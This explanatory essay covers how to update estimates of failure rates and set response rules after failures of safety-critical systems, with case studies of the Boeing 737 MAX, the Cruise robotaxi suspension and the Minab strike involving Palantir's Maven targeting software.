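Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that self-driving cars could improve quickly without widespread use, an assumption that now looks doubtful. In total, Waymo's driverless cars have covered less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year, yet they already have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. A small, staged release seems to have produced much of the improvement Kalra and Groves expected from a large one. Delay still does harm, because replacing the country's cars takes decades.

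Their policy also depends on knowing that a car is 10% safer, and RAND concedes that there is no accepted way to tell. Measuring a death rate to within 10% would take about 35 billion miles of driving, four times as many as measuring it to within 20%, so a regulator would have to judge by injuries and less serious crashes.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, reply that releasing cars early may expose today's road users to extra danger for the benefit of future ones. They add that future benefits may need discounting because they might never arrive. This is a strong objection to releasing cars that could be worse than human drivers, but a weaker one to Kalra and Groves's proposal, in which the cars are safer from the start. Even then, cyclists could face more danger while passengers face less.

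Kalra's conclusion was more moderate than the model's results implied. She warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and said the right time to introduce driverless vehicles was probably when they were somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband was then president of Nuro, which develops driverless vehicles, and said he had no influence on the work.

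### How far one failure should move an estimate

Once a system is in use, a failure raises its estimated failure rate less if it already has a long record. A system that has failed 20 times in 100 million uses has a rate of 0.20 per million, and one more failure raises it to 0.21. If another system has failed once in 1 million uses, one more failure doubles its rate from 1 to 2 per million.

Those figures leave out anything people knew before the system's first use. The gamma–Poisson update includes it. Beliefs about the failure rate λ take the form of a gamma distribution, which has two settings, *a* and *b*. Choosing them amounts to acting as if one had already seen *a* failures in *b* uses. If the system then fails *k* times in *n* uses, the Poisson formula makes the probability of that result proportional to λ^*k* × e^(−*n*λ). Multiplying the two gives:

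λ^(*a*−1) × e^(−*b*λ) × λ^*k* × e^(−*n*λ) = λ^(*a*+*k*−1) × e^(−(*b*+*n*)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with *a* + *k* in place of *a* and *b* + *n* in place of *b*. Its average is the new estimate:

estimated failure rate = (*a* + *k*) ÷ (*b* + *n*)

Suppose an engineer gives tests before release about as much weight as seeing 1 failure in 2 million uses. The table lists failure rates per million uses.

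| Record in use | Record alone | After one more failure | With the earlier tests | After one more failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20 failures in 100 million uses** | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| **1 failure in 1 million uses** | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The tests hardly matter beside the long record, but with the short one they turn a doubling into a 50% increase.

With a short record, the estimated failure rate can depend heavily on the starting numbers. Two engineers might both expect 0.5 failures per million uses, the first on evidence worth 0.1 failures in 200,000 uses and the second on evidence worth 10 failures in 20 million. After one failure in the first million uses, the first engineer's estimate rises to 0.92 failures per million and the second's to 0.52.

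In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) therefore warn against choosing a distribution for mathematical convenience, the usual reason for choosing a gamma. They ask assessors only for a claim they can defend, such as being 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. They then base the conclusion on the distribution least favourable to the system among those that fit the claim. A simpler precaution is to repeat the calculation with several values of *a* and *b* and see whether the decision changes.

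A failure also takes time to make up for. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), each additional failure significantly increases the testing needed to support a reliability claim. After one more failure, going by the records alone, the system with 20 failures would need 5 million failure-free uses to return to its old failure rate. The system with one failure would need 1 million, as many as in its whole record so far.

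### When the old record misleads

The gamma–Poisson update assumes that failures are independent, that the underlying rate stays constant and that someone counts every failure, and each of these assumptions can be wrong.

A payment program that can't handle 29 February may work perfectly for three years, then crash on every machine on the same day because every copy has the same fault. The three good years are no reassurance, since none of them included that date. After such a failure, the useful estimate is how often the copies will encounter the same situation.

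*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version of the software that was tested. If this rule were applied strictly, every update, even one that only changed the colour of a menu, would reset a car's record to zero.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, look for a middle way between keeping an old record and discarding it when conditions change. In their example, a driverless car has operated in a city in winter, and an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A record of 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure then provides as much evidence as about 120 such scenarios in summer.

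That conversion rate is specific to their example, which didn't involve new software, but the principle of discounting still applies. If an engineer discounted a record of 20 failures in 100 million uses at the same rate, it would count as 2.4 failures in 12 million. The estimate would still be 0.20 per million, but one more failure would raise it to 0.28, compared with 0.21 without the discount. Discounting isn't enough when the new conditions are clearly harder, because the old rate is then too low as well as less certain.

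**Hidden failures.** If a company has reported only half its failures, its true failure rate is twice the published one. A regulator who discovers one hidden failure has reason to doubt the rest of the record, so the regulator's estimate of that rate can rise sharply even without any new failures.

### The 737 MAX

Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. A Lion Air crash in October 2018 killed 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019 killed 157 (Claims Journal, *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes*, 2020).

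In both crashes, software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down. It relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The Lion Air jet's sensor was wrong by 21 degrees, so MCAS reacted to a steep angle that didn't exist. Every MAX had the same software, and a sensor could fail on any of them.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, understood much of this after the first crash. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the FAA forecast in December 2018 that there would be more than 15 further fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life, about one every two years, if Boeing didn't fix MCAS. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying and relied on pilots to cope until the fix, which it expected by July 2019. In the five months between the crashes, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more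 aircraft, bringing the fleet to 387.

The forecast assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. Boeing also changed MCAS during flight testing without redoing its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report in a harsh tone, but the forecast comes from FAA documents.

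By March 2019, crews had lost two aircraft in three known cases, which made it harder to argue that the pilots were the weak point. If only one pilot in a hundred would fail, the chance of at least two losses in three cases would be about 1 in 3,000. The pil
explanation was easier to defend after the first crash, which the FAA's head of safety called a "one-off". Another crew had landed the same jet safely with the same fault the day before that crash.

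The case for grounding the MAX was that investigators had found a cause that every copy shared and that could kill everyone on board, and airlines had safe older aircraft to use instead. Most of that was already true after the first crash, so the FAA could reasonably have grounded the MAX then. The case didn't depend on a precise crash rate, which two crashes would normally be too few to estimate. The FAA let the aircraft return in November 2020, after Boeing had redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors.

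### Cruise

California's Department of Motor Vehicles also suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service after a single event. Three weeks earlier, on 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in a San Francisco crash, according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023).

The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites several legal grounds for the suspension, including that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to *Cruise Shuts Down Self Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns*, the department said Cruise had at first failed to provide the complete video, while Cruise said it had shared the material promptly and on its own initiative.

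The dragging pointed to a fault in how Cruise's software behaved after a collision, and other Cruise cars would presumably have done the same. But one crash could not show that the cars were worse than human drivers on average.

According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Cruise claimed a large safety advantage based on its own data. The argument that the suspension sent passengers back to more dangerous human drivers depends on that data, but the department's complaint was partly that it couldn't rely on what Cruise told it. An outside audit of the crash reports would have been a better answer than a longer list of safe miles.

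The suspension had no end date, but the department told Cruise what it had to do to get the permits back. It also let Cruise continue testing with a safety driver, so the company could still collect evidence at lower risk. Cruise instead halted its robotaxis across the country.

### A school strike and no public error record

Maven is a US military targeting system that uses AI software from the company Palantir. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a US strike hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg, says that the strike killed 123 children and that Pentagon investigators blamed faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive use of Maven. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) says the site had changed,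 but the military hadn't adequately updated its record of it.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Outsiders can't check either account. In July, Mabourakh (2026) complained that the investigation's findings remained secret in *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done*, an opinion piece critical of the government. The Pentagon still had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

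Both accounts could be partly true. Software can process an old record as its designers intended and still put a school on a target list. Whether the staff relied on it too much depends on what they checked and how much time they had.

Newsweek reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One known error in 1,000 strikes would mean an error rate of 0.1% only if no other strike hit the wrong place, and outsiders don't know how many did. There is also no published error rate for analysts working without Maven. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that the company now emphasises civilian protection, which is an aim rather than a measured result.

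We therefore can't tell from the strike, or from the lack of public evidence against the software, whether Maven makes more or fewer mistakes than people do. Until there is a record of Maven's performance, limited use would mean at least that someone checks recent images to confirm what each building is before a strike. If the figures must stay secret, the military could still give an independent inspector the number of targets, errors and human rejections.

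### Deciding the response in advance

After a serious failure, a company with money at stake will look for reasons to keep the system running, and a frightened public may want to ban it. Both will have less influence if the operator and regulator have agreed beforehand how to respond. Koopman (2024) recommends that developers state their release criteria in advance and track the relevant measurements, and lists withholding information among the actions that reduce trust.

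A simple running test called a cumulative sum works well when failures are frequent and minor. Suppose 2 failures per million uses are acceptable and 4 are not. After every million uses, the operator adds the number of new failures to a running total and subtracts 3, which lies between the two rates. If the total falls below zero, the operator resets it to zero. If it reaches 5, the operator cuts back use.

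| Million uses | New failures | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| **1st** | 2 | 0 |
| **2nd** | 3 | 0 |
| **3rd** | 1 | 0 |
| **4th** | 4 | 1 |
| **5th** | 5 | 3 |
| **6th** | 3 | 3 |
| **7th** | 5 | 5 (cut back) |

If the true rate stays at 2 failures per million uses, this test gives a false alarm about once every 190 million uses on average. If the rate doubles to 4, the test takes about 5 million uses to detect the change. A rule that waited for 7 failures within a single million uses would give false alarms about as rarely, but would take about 9 million uses to detect the doubling. The operator can choose a limit other than 5, though a lower limit causes more false alarms and a higher one slows detection.

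An operator who counted only deaths would react far too late, so the operator also needs to watch for warning signs such as near misses and emergency takeovers by people. A rise in these is a good reason to investigate, but a fall is weaker evidence of safety. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on the trend in takeovers.

Some events call for a response whatever the running total is:

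| Event | Immediate response | Condition for restoring use |
|---|---|---|
| **The running total reaches its limit** | Return to supervised use | The cause is clear, and the rate is acceptable over an agreed number of uses |
| **A severe failure with a cause that other copies share** | Stop the affected function in every copy | A fix passes repeated tests in the same situation |
| **A major update or harder conditions** | Go back to an earlier stage of release | Enough new evidence, with the old record discounted |
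| **Missing or misleading reports** | Stop unsupervised use | An outside audit of the full record |

The safety of the alternative should affect how strict these rules are. Grounding an airliner adds little risk if passengers can fly on another one, but switching off a hospital's best diagnostic program may cause more missed diseases than leaving it on with a doctor checking each result.

The test for restoring use should count encounters with the situation that caused the failure. Suppose a driverless car used to enter 1 in 50 of the closed lanes it met. By the rule of three, passing 150 closed lanes without entering one shows only that the new software is probably no worse than the old. Showing a tenfold improvement would take 1,500 closed lanes without an entry.
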